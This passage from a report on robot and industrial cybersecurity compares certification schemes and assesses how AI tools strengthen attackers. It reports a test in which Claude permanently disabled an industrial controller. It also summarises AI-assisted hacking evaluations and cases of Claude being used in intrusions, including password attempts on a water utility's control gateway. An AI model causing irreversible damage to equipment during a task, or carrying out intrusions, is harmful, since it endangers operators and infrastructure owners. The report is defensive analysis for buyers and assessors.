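Only the check of security functions becomes more demanding at higher levels. The process assessment has no level, and the record review and the scan are the same from SL 1 to SL 4, except for how much risk from known problems may remain. A component certified at SL 4 therefore has more security functions than one certified at SL 2, but the laboratory has not tried harder to break into it.

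The four parts do not include a penetration test by the laboratory, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. Part 4-1 requires suppliers to run such tests during development, so the assessors may see the results. But the scheme does not match the effort of these tests to the attacker who defines the level. The scan finds only flaws that someone has already reported, so it would probably have missed the fixed encryption keys in the Unitree G1 before Mayoral-Vilches described them.

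Until 2019, laboratories also sent devices malformed messages and floods of traffic to see whether the devices' essential functions kept working. The institute dropped this test when it extended the scheme from embedded devices to other components. Components must still have protection against floods, but a buyer should ask the robot maker how it tested the controller, because an overloaded controller might be slow to stop an arm.

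An initial certificate covers one version of a component. The scheme has procedures for extending it to later versions, but a robot that receives monthly updates may often run a version the certificate doesn't cover yet. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers know about, the owner should install it rather than keep the certified version, and ask the supplier when the certificate will cover the new one.

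Buyers cannot look up the details of an assessment because the laboratory keeps them private and gives its report to the supplier. The ISA Security Compliance Institute lists a certified component on its website only if the supplier agrees. A claim may therefore be true even if the component is not listed, but a missing entry is a good reason to ask for the certificate and the report.

Industrial devices that connect to the internet can have a separate certificate with two tiers instead of four levels. ISAGCA's *Building a Resilient World* cites a study that found the existing certificates covered about 90 per cent of the desired criteria for such devices. The device certificate's additions include 23 functional requirements, seven of which concern keeping parts of a device separate. A robot that communicates with its maker's cloud servers could have this certificate, but a buyer should not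 assume that the certificate's tiers correspond to SL 1 and SL 2.

### Tests matched to the attacker

Common Criteria evaluators attack the product themselves. The maker chooses one of five grades of vulnerability assessment, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the product must resist every attack up to a certain attack potential, which is a score for the effort an attack takes. A higher grade therefore means a harder test, unlike with an ISASecure certificate.

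Evaluators do not have to test beyond the chosen grade. CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), guidance from the Swedish certification body for IT security, gives the example of AVA_VAN.2, which requires a product to resist attackers with Basic potential. If evaluators find a weakness that takes Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit, they report it as a "residual" vulnerability, and the product can still pass. They do not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more.

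The residual vulnerabilities show a buyer what a slightly stronger attacker might do. But an AVA_VAN.2 report that lists none does not rule out weaknesses that only experts could exploit, because the evaluators did not look for them.

CSEC also tells evaluators to repeat their search for publicly known flaws if 30 days or more pass between the search and the final version of the report. The certificate may remain valid for years, even though a clean search result can become outdated within weeks.

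The main weakness of a Common Criteria claim is that the maker can write it, in a document called the security target. A robot maker could include logins and encrypted storage but leave out remote updates, and the evaluators might then spend weeks attacking the login without ever sending the robot an altered update. Part 4-2 has a fixed list of requirements, so a supplier cannot leave out updates. An ISASecure certificate is therefore better evidence that a controller has a broad set of protections, though a Common Criteria certificate is better evidence that those in its security target withstand attack.

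### Basic, substantial and high

The EU's Cybersecurity Act, which is separate from the Cyber Resilience Act, provides for certificates at three levels. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. The table follows the consolidated text published by the European Union (2025).

| Level | Attackers in the definition | Minimum evaluation | Who may confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None; only "known basic risks" | Review of technical documents | An accredited body, or the maker if the scheme allows it |
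| Substantial | "Limited skills and resources" | Review for publicly known flaws; tests that security functions work | Usually an accredited body |
| High | "Significant skills and resources" | As for substantial, plus penetration testing | A national authority, or a body with its approval or delegation |

The Act's "substantial" level is close to SL 2 in IEC 62443, and its "high" level covers attackers whom IEC 62443 divides between SL 3 and SL 4. "Basic" has no close equivalent, because SL 1 covers only mistakes and casual misuse. These comparisons are based on wording, and a certificate on one scale does not prove a level on the other. Neither the Act nor the IEC 62443 levels give figures for skills or resources.

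The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which sets out the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, is more specific. It offers only two levels, "substantial" and "high", does not allow makers to assess themselves, and ties each level to the grades of vulnerability assessment.

| Grade | Attacks the product has to resist | EU level |
|---|---|---|
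| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Up to Enhanced-Basic | High |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Up to Moderate | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Up to High | High |

"High" therefore covers a wide range. Suppose one expert with public information and unlimited access to a product needs a month and specialised equipment to break into it. The attack scores 14 points (4 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment), which is Moderate. A product that fails against this attack could still pass at AVA_VAN.3 and receive a "high" certificate. One person working for a month is closer to RAND's OC2 than to a state, and most people would not call that "significant" resources.

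Buyers can see the difference if the product carries the scheme's label, because the label must show the AVA_VAN grade beside the EU level. The certificate or its report must also make clear whether the certification covers the whole product or only parts of it.

The European Commission allows robot makers to use the strictest tests, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, only for types of product with an agreed evaluation method, or in exceptional cases that a national authority approves.

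A certificate normally lasts up to five years, and the products on sale must be "strictly identical" to the certified one. This is hard to reconcile with frequent security updates. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the scheme's rules on series of related products and on assurance continuity (how a certificate carries over when a product changes).

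The Act may also change. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). Member states were still negotiating it at the end of November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

### Certified components in a failed installation

Suppose the owner of a small warehouse targets SL 2 under all seven headings. The owner buys robot controllers, onboard computers, a fleet server and a network gateway, all with genuine SL 2 certificates, and the installer sets them up correctly.

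In the first month, the night-shift technicians find their individual logins slow, so their supervisor lets them all use hers. The installer also connects a mobile modem to the fleet server so he can adjust the robots' routes from home. He forgets to remove it, and nobody adds it to the network drawings.

The gateway can block all traffic that the owner has not explicitly allowed, as SL 2 requires, and the installer has switched this on. But the modem's traffic does not pass through the gateway. A stranger who finds the modem and learns the supervisor's password can send commands to the robots, and the log will record them under the supervisor's name.

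The shared login reduces identification to SL 1. The modem reduces it further to SL 0, because even SL 1 requires control over access from outside networks. The modem also reduces data flow to SL 0, because nobody controls what crosses the boundary there. In the usual order, the achieved levels are (0,2,2,2,0,2,2), although every component is still capable of SL 2.

The next table shows which checks would reveal the two faults.

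| Check | Shared login | Modem |
|---|---|---|
| Read the component certificates | No | No |
| Compare the drawings with the SL 2 requirements | No | No |
| Compare the login records with the staff rota | Yes | No |
| Watch a technician log in | Yes | No |
| Read the gateway's records | No | No |
| Compare every connection on the server with the drawings | No | Yes |
| Hire penetration testers | Perhaps | Perhaps |

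The login records would show the supervisor logged in at opposite ends of the building in the same minute, or on nights when she was on holiday. The modem is harder to find. It is not one of the certified components, so it may not respond to the automatic inventory that SL 2 components have to support. Someone has to open the server cabinet and trace the cables. Penetration testers who relied on the drawings would attack the gateway and could miss the modem.

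ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* describes a scheme that certifies installed systems and took effect in February 2026. ISASecure (2024) had said that suppliers had widely adopted product certification but site owners relied on a patchwork of assessments.

Under the new scheme, the owner has to provide an up-to-date inventory and a risk assessment that follows part 3-2. The evaluators then examine how the owner uses the products' security functions to meet each zone's target. This should reveal the shared login. They will find the modem only if they compare the inventory with the actual equipment.

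The scheme offers inspections and certificates, which are easy to confuse. After an inspection, the owner receives a report listing any failures and a letter confirming that the evaluation is complete. The warehouse owner could therefore show customers a genuine letter even if the report described both faults. A certificate requires the system to meet the scheme's criteria. It lasts three years and involves periodic reviews.

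The owner also chooses which system to have evaluated, and must be fully accountable for all of that system's equipment and external connections. A warehouse that rents its robots and lets the manufacturer run the fleet server might not meet this requirement.

Both kinds of evaluation describe the site at one point in time, and an installer could connect another modem the next day. PLCnext gives the example of a company that changes its rules for user accounts but does not delete the old ones. The warehouse owner could catch most such changes by checking the accounts against the staff list and the connections against the drawings once a month.

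### Why high levels are hard to confirm

Testers can disprove a claimed level with one successful attack, but a failed attack may be only weak evidence that the system meets it. This is less of a problem at SL 2, because testers can use the same published tools as the attacker and try most of the obvious attacks within days. At the highest levels, no ordinary test comes close to matching the attacker's abilities.

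Five testers who attack a system for six weeks do 30 person-weeks of work. RAND's OC4 has 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, about 170 times as much. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people for three years would have 5,200 times as much as the testers. The testers also have to obey the law, so they cannot blackmail an employee or break into a supplier's factory.

A simple calculation shows how little such a test adds. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system could withstand an OC4 operation. If it could not, the testers would have a 10 per cent chance of finding out. They find nothing. The chance that the system could withstand the operation is now

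0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The test has raised the assessor's confidence from 50 to 53 per cent. If the testers had been 90 per cent likely to find an existing weakness, the same result would have raised it to 91 per cent. The value of a clean test therefore depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness, and nobody can estimate this well for attacks by states.

Real attacks would be better evidence, but many of RAND's experts say the best-resourced ones rarely become public. Spies try to leave no trace, and an organisation that discovers them may prefer not to disclose it. A supplier that reports no breaches in ten years may have strong security, or may have failed to notice its breaches.

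An owner can learn more from a test by giving the testers things that a state would take months to obtain, such as the source code, an administrator's login or control of one robot. If testers who control one robot cannot reach the others, that is some evidence that the inner defences work, however an attacker might get past the outer ones. The owner can also measure how long the staff take to notice the intrusion.

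A supplier that claims a high level should describe the test behind the claim. "Eight testers with the source code and an administrator's login worked for ten weeks and did not reach the signing key" is more informative than "SL 4", because readers can judge how far the test falls short of the attacker they expect.

### Certification and actual breaches

A certificate, like the level it confirms, does not include an estimate of how many breaches it prevents.

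Wetzels and colleagues found a trivial weakness in every family of industrial products they examined, and they point out that vulnerable products often have security certificates. This is good evidence that a certificate does not rule out basic flaws. The researchers did not compare breach rates, so their work does not show that certified products are breached as often as others.

Breach rates at certified and uncertified sites are hard to compare. Careful owners are probably more likely to buy certified products, so their sites might have fewer breaches even if the certificates made no difference. Better monitoring can make certified sites look worse, because they detect more of their breaches. Suppose 100 certified sites suffer 10 breaches and notice 8, while 100 other sites suffer 20 and notice 5. The certified sites would report more breaches despite having half as many. At SL 4 there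 would also be too few certified products and known state attacks for a reliable comparison.

A further problem with studying product certificates is that the warehouse with the modem would count as a certified site. Certificates for installed systems are a better basis for research. ISASecure expects insurers to use its site evaluations, and insurers also know which customers claim for cyberattacks. They could compare claims from certified sites with claims from uncertified sites of the same size and industry. Part 1-3 of the IEC 62443 series is due to cover measuring conformity in numbers, but ISAGCA listed it as unreleased in June 2025.

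## Grading again when AI strengthens the attacker

A certificate records that a product or site met a list of requirements on a particular day. Attackers can improve after that day, and AI tools are now strengthening many of them at once. This especially affects levels graded by attacker, because they depend on skill being scarce and rising with resources. In IEC 62443, for example, SL 2 covers attackers with generic skills and low resources, and SL 3 covers those with specialist skills and moderate resources.

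AI tools weaken the link between an attacker's skill and resources. Someone with a few hundred dollars and no knowledge of robots can use a model to examine one, and may get expertise that a criminal group would once have had to hire. But that person still has no colleagues, no informant at the manufacturer and no laboratory.

### Three robots in seven hours

In *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues reported using an AI tool called CAI to examine three consumer robots, giving it only the product names. CAI looked for each robot's network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, confirmed that an attacker could exploit those weaknesses.

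| Robot | Flaws | Possible result of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Access to all 267 mowers connected to the maker's server |
| Hypershell powered exoskeleton | 12 | Commands to the motors that move the wearer's legs |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Loss of suction while the robot is on a window |

CAI found the 38 flaws in about seven hours. The researchers estimate that specialists would have needed 33 hours.

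The study is weaker evidence about unskilled attackers than its conclusions suggest. Human operators guided the tool and intervened when its tests reached the makers' cloud servers, so nobody measured what a beginner could do alone. The times are approximate and do not come from a controlled comparison. A separate human-led team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. The researchers write that such findings used to take months, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 33 hours. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI.

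Many of the flaws were also basic. All three robots had serious authentication failures, such as accepting commands without a login. IEC 62443 requires people to log in even at SL 1, the lowest level, so these robots would probably have failed it. The study is good evidence that AI quickly finds missing protections, but it offers little evidence about how a robot with SL 3 features would fare.

### Tests of AI against industrial systems

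The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks of graded difficulty. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeds at 73 per cent of them, according to AISI.

These tasks test separate skills, so AISI also built simulations that require a chain of steps. One is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos completed the first in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI cautioned that the results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

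Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos can do. AISI's results are useful here because they come from a government evaluator, not the company selling the model.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Three produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 per cent. The models received information about the targets and had to work out the steps. The percentages measure only planning, and a plan can still fail when someone tries to carry it out.

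Carrying out the technical work can be much harder. Forescout gave Claude a working attack on one industrial controller and asked it to adapt the attack to a similar model from the same maker. The last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in computing. Throughout, an expert had to supply missing information and steer Claude away from dead ends. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. When the team tried to extend the attack, Claude permanently disabled the controller.

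The result came from Claude Opus 4.6, which was not the strongest model available. The main problem was harder than producing variants of the attack. Once the AI had solved it, it produced two working variants within 12 minutes. An attacker with many similar controllers to choose from would benefit most from that speed.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

An unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. While exploring the network, Claude recognised a server as a gateway to the control systems and tried many passwords on it. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that these attempts failed and that the attacker used no new techniques against industrial equipment. Claude supplied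 knowledge of the server's purpose that a thief looking for customer records might have lacked.

In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), five American agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a broader campaign in which attackers were using AI to write scripts against a common family of industrial controllers. The attackers looked for controllers that were reachable from the internet and had old software or weak passwords. The agencies thought the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools.

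Neither case involved an attacker who used AI to stop a plant, and in both the attackers looked for familiar weaknesses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the clearest example of skill without matching resources. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. Some readings of IEC 62443 reserve the ability to exploit unknown flaws for SL 4. But one of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so the students were not ordinary beginners.

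Spending is also becoming a less reliable guide to an attacker's class. Anthropic describes a politically motivated campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen access to AI services. An assessor who counted only what the attacker spent would have classed the operation too low.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk based on the attacker, the help the AI could give and the actual or possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

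The attackers' technical skill was a poor predictor of the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28 squared). This supports judging skill and resources separately. The evidence is limited because Claude itself graded the attackers' skill, better detection may explain part of the increase, and the score counts possible as well as actual harm. Anthropic also cannot see what people do with other companies' models or with downloaded models.

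No general surge in attacks had appeared by September 2026. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that disclosures of flaws had reached record levels without a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. Attackers may be slow to adopt AI tools, or victims may not have noticed the attacks yet. An owner therefore has reason to check old assessments, but not to assume that every attacker is now an expert.

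### How the grade changes

The small warehouse has a target of SL 2 under every heading. Its owner expected attackers with low resources and common know-how, for which the German railway method gives SL 2. If an AI tool gives those attackers system-specific know-how, the same method gives SL 3. The robots would be unchanged and their SL 2 certificates still correct, but their capability would be below the new target.

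The owner could instead keep the target at SL 2 and decide that "generic skills" now include the use of AI. The gap would remain, because the committee chose the SL 2 requirements with a weaker attacker in mind. It would be harder to see, since the target and the certificates would both still be marked SL 2.

The railway method also becomes less useful as know-how spreads. If every attacker had extended know-how, no zone exposed to deliberate attack could start below SL 3, and a criminal group would get the same preliminary level as a state. An assessor would then have to distinguish the two by what AI does not supply, such as inside access, staff on site and the patience to wait years.

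A score for effort changes more gradually. In the earlier Common Criteria example, extracting a secret from a robot's controller scored 24 points, assuming an expert would need three months. The middle column below assumes that AI speeds up the work about fivefold, as in the consumer robot study, and that a proficient person can replace the expert. The last column assumes that AI doesn't reduce the effort, as Forescout thought possible in its experiment.

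| Factor | With effective AI help | With no saving |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 10 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 15 (Moderate) | 24 (High) |

If this were the controller's only weakness, the controller would pass AVA_VAN.4 with the attack rated at 24 points and fail with it rated at 15. Nobody has measured which figure is more accurate for this kind of attack, so an assessment should state both. The points for access and equipment stay the same because the attacker still needs a robot to study and the tools to open it.

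AI weakens some safeguards more than others. A rare protocol or an undocumented service menu delays only people who do not understand it, and they may now be able to learn it from an AI model in minutes. Locking the service socket or removing an internet connection that the robot does not need works just as well against an attacker with an AI tool. The owner can start by listing the safeguards that depend on an attacker's ignorance and checking what protection would remain without them.

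### Four possible remedies

**Levels could be defined by effort.** For example, a standard could require a robot to withstand a competent person who spends 200 hours and $5,000 on the best public AI tools. Unlike "generic skills", this requirement would become visibly easier or harder to meet as the tools changed. But effort is hard to measure fully. Forescout's $535.74 figure leaves out the researcher's time and expertise, which were essential, and applies only to attacks that someone has tried.

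**A security grade should have an expiry date.** ISASecure's certificates for installed systems last three years. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over three years, the slower rate would multiply the length by about 23 and the faster rate by about 200. Two later models exceeded both trends. Longer tasks do not translate directly into successful attacks, and the trend may not last, but three years is a long time to rely on one penetration test.

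The list of security functions stays accurate for longer than the attack test results, since a robot that supports individual accounts will still support them next year. A certificate could therefore have two expiry dates, perhaps three years away for the functions and one year for the attack tests. Even then, the test results can become outdated within the year if AI improves suddenly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version of Mythos passed AISI's industrial simulation after earlier versions had failed it.

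Buyers could raise the minimum by demanding SL 3 where they now accept SL 2. This is easy to write into a contract, and some of SL 3's added requirements would help, such as a second proof of identity for anyone connecting from outside. But it would do little about the most common failures. The controllers in the agencies' warning had weak or default passwords, and the consumer robots lacked protections that belong at SL 1. Enforcing SL 2 on every connected robot would probably prevent more attacks than raising the minimum to SL 3. SL 3 could be kept for zones that outsiders can reach.

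**Testing with the same tools.** Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend that makers run AI-assisted tests before they sell a robot. A few hours of testing costs far less than recalling a fleet. A clean result means only that one tool, used in one way, found nothing, and a better model might find a flaw the following month. The tests can also be dangerous. After Forescout's experience, nobody should run an AI tool against a working robot with people nearby. The maker should use a spare robot, with its arm secured and its connection to other customers' robots cut.

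Testing is the best of the four remedies to start with, because it finds flaws that the maker can fix. It can also support the other three. If the test report lists the model, the hours, the cost and the amount of human help, the buyer has a rough measure of effort and can tell from the model's name when the test has become outdated.

### Defenders gain too, but robots are slow to fix

Defenders can use the same models, often with better information. A robot maker has the source code and design documents, can search for flaws before the first sale, and can protect every customer with one fix. In January 2026 Anthropic described a project with an American national laboratory that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do. Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) expect AI to help both sides,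 since industrial systems have long been hard both to attack and to defend.

This argument is strong for software that updates itself overnight but weaker for robots, whose updates need safety tests first. Suppose the warehouse owner needs six weeks to test that the arm still stops in time. If attackers need two months to turn the published fix into an attack, the robots are patched before the attack is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one week, the robots are exposed for five weeks. Faster discovery helps the owner only if testing and installation also become faster.

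Sometimes a maker does not fix a flaw. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to report the flaws in the exoskeleton, Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing such reports. A buyer should therefore ask how a maker handles reports, how quickly it fixes serious flaws and how many years it will keep fixing them. Forescout warns owners that "hard to exploit" is becoming a weaker reason to leave a controller's flaw unfixed.

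Owners also need a plan for the weeks when a flaw has no fix. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) recommends keeping a register of known flaws in every robot model on site, preparing to take robots out of service, and working out the cost of the downtime in advance. The last step matters because a single flaw may affect the whole fleet. Researchers found a flaw in several Unitree models that could let a hijacked robot infect others within radio range. A warehouse that cannot work without its robots should decide before an attack whether to keep them running at lower speed or away from people.

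### Events that should trigger a new assessment

Few owners can afford a full assessment every time a new AI model appears. They can recheck the affected zones and the assumptions about attackers, and go further if the result changes. Any of these events should prompt at least that:

- **A model passes a relevant test that earlier models failed.** An industrial simulation matters more to a robot owner than a general programming test.
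- **A model with similar abilities becomes available to download.** Its developer can no longer ban people who misuse it.
- **Someone publishes a flaw in the robot or in a component it shares with other products.** The owner should also ask whether an attack on a related model could be adapted.
- **A government agency or the maker reports attacks on similar equipment.** Preparation counts, even if nobody has yet caused damage.
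- **A fix is late, or the maker stops supplying fixes.** An assessment that assumed prompt updates no longer applies.
- **Researchers weaken an encryption method that the robot relies on.** This affects logins and updates as well as stored data.
- **The robot gets a new connection, a new learned model or permission to do more.** Each can give an attacker a new way in or increase the possible harm.
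- **The robot moves to a place where strangers can touch it, or starts serving a more attractive target.** Either change can bring in attackers whom the owner had left out.
- **Staff find an intrusion, an unexplained account or a device missing from the drawings.** The achieved level may have been wrong for some time.
- **A year passes without any of these events.** The owner may have missed one.
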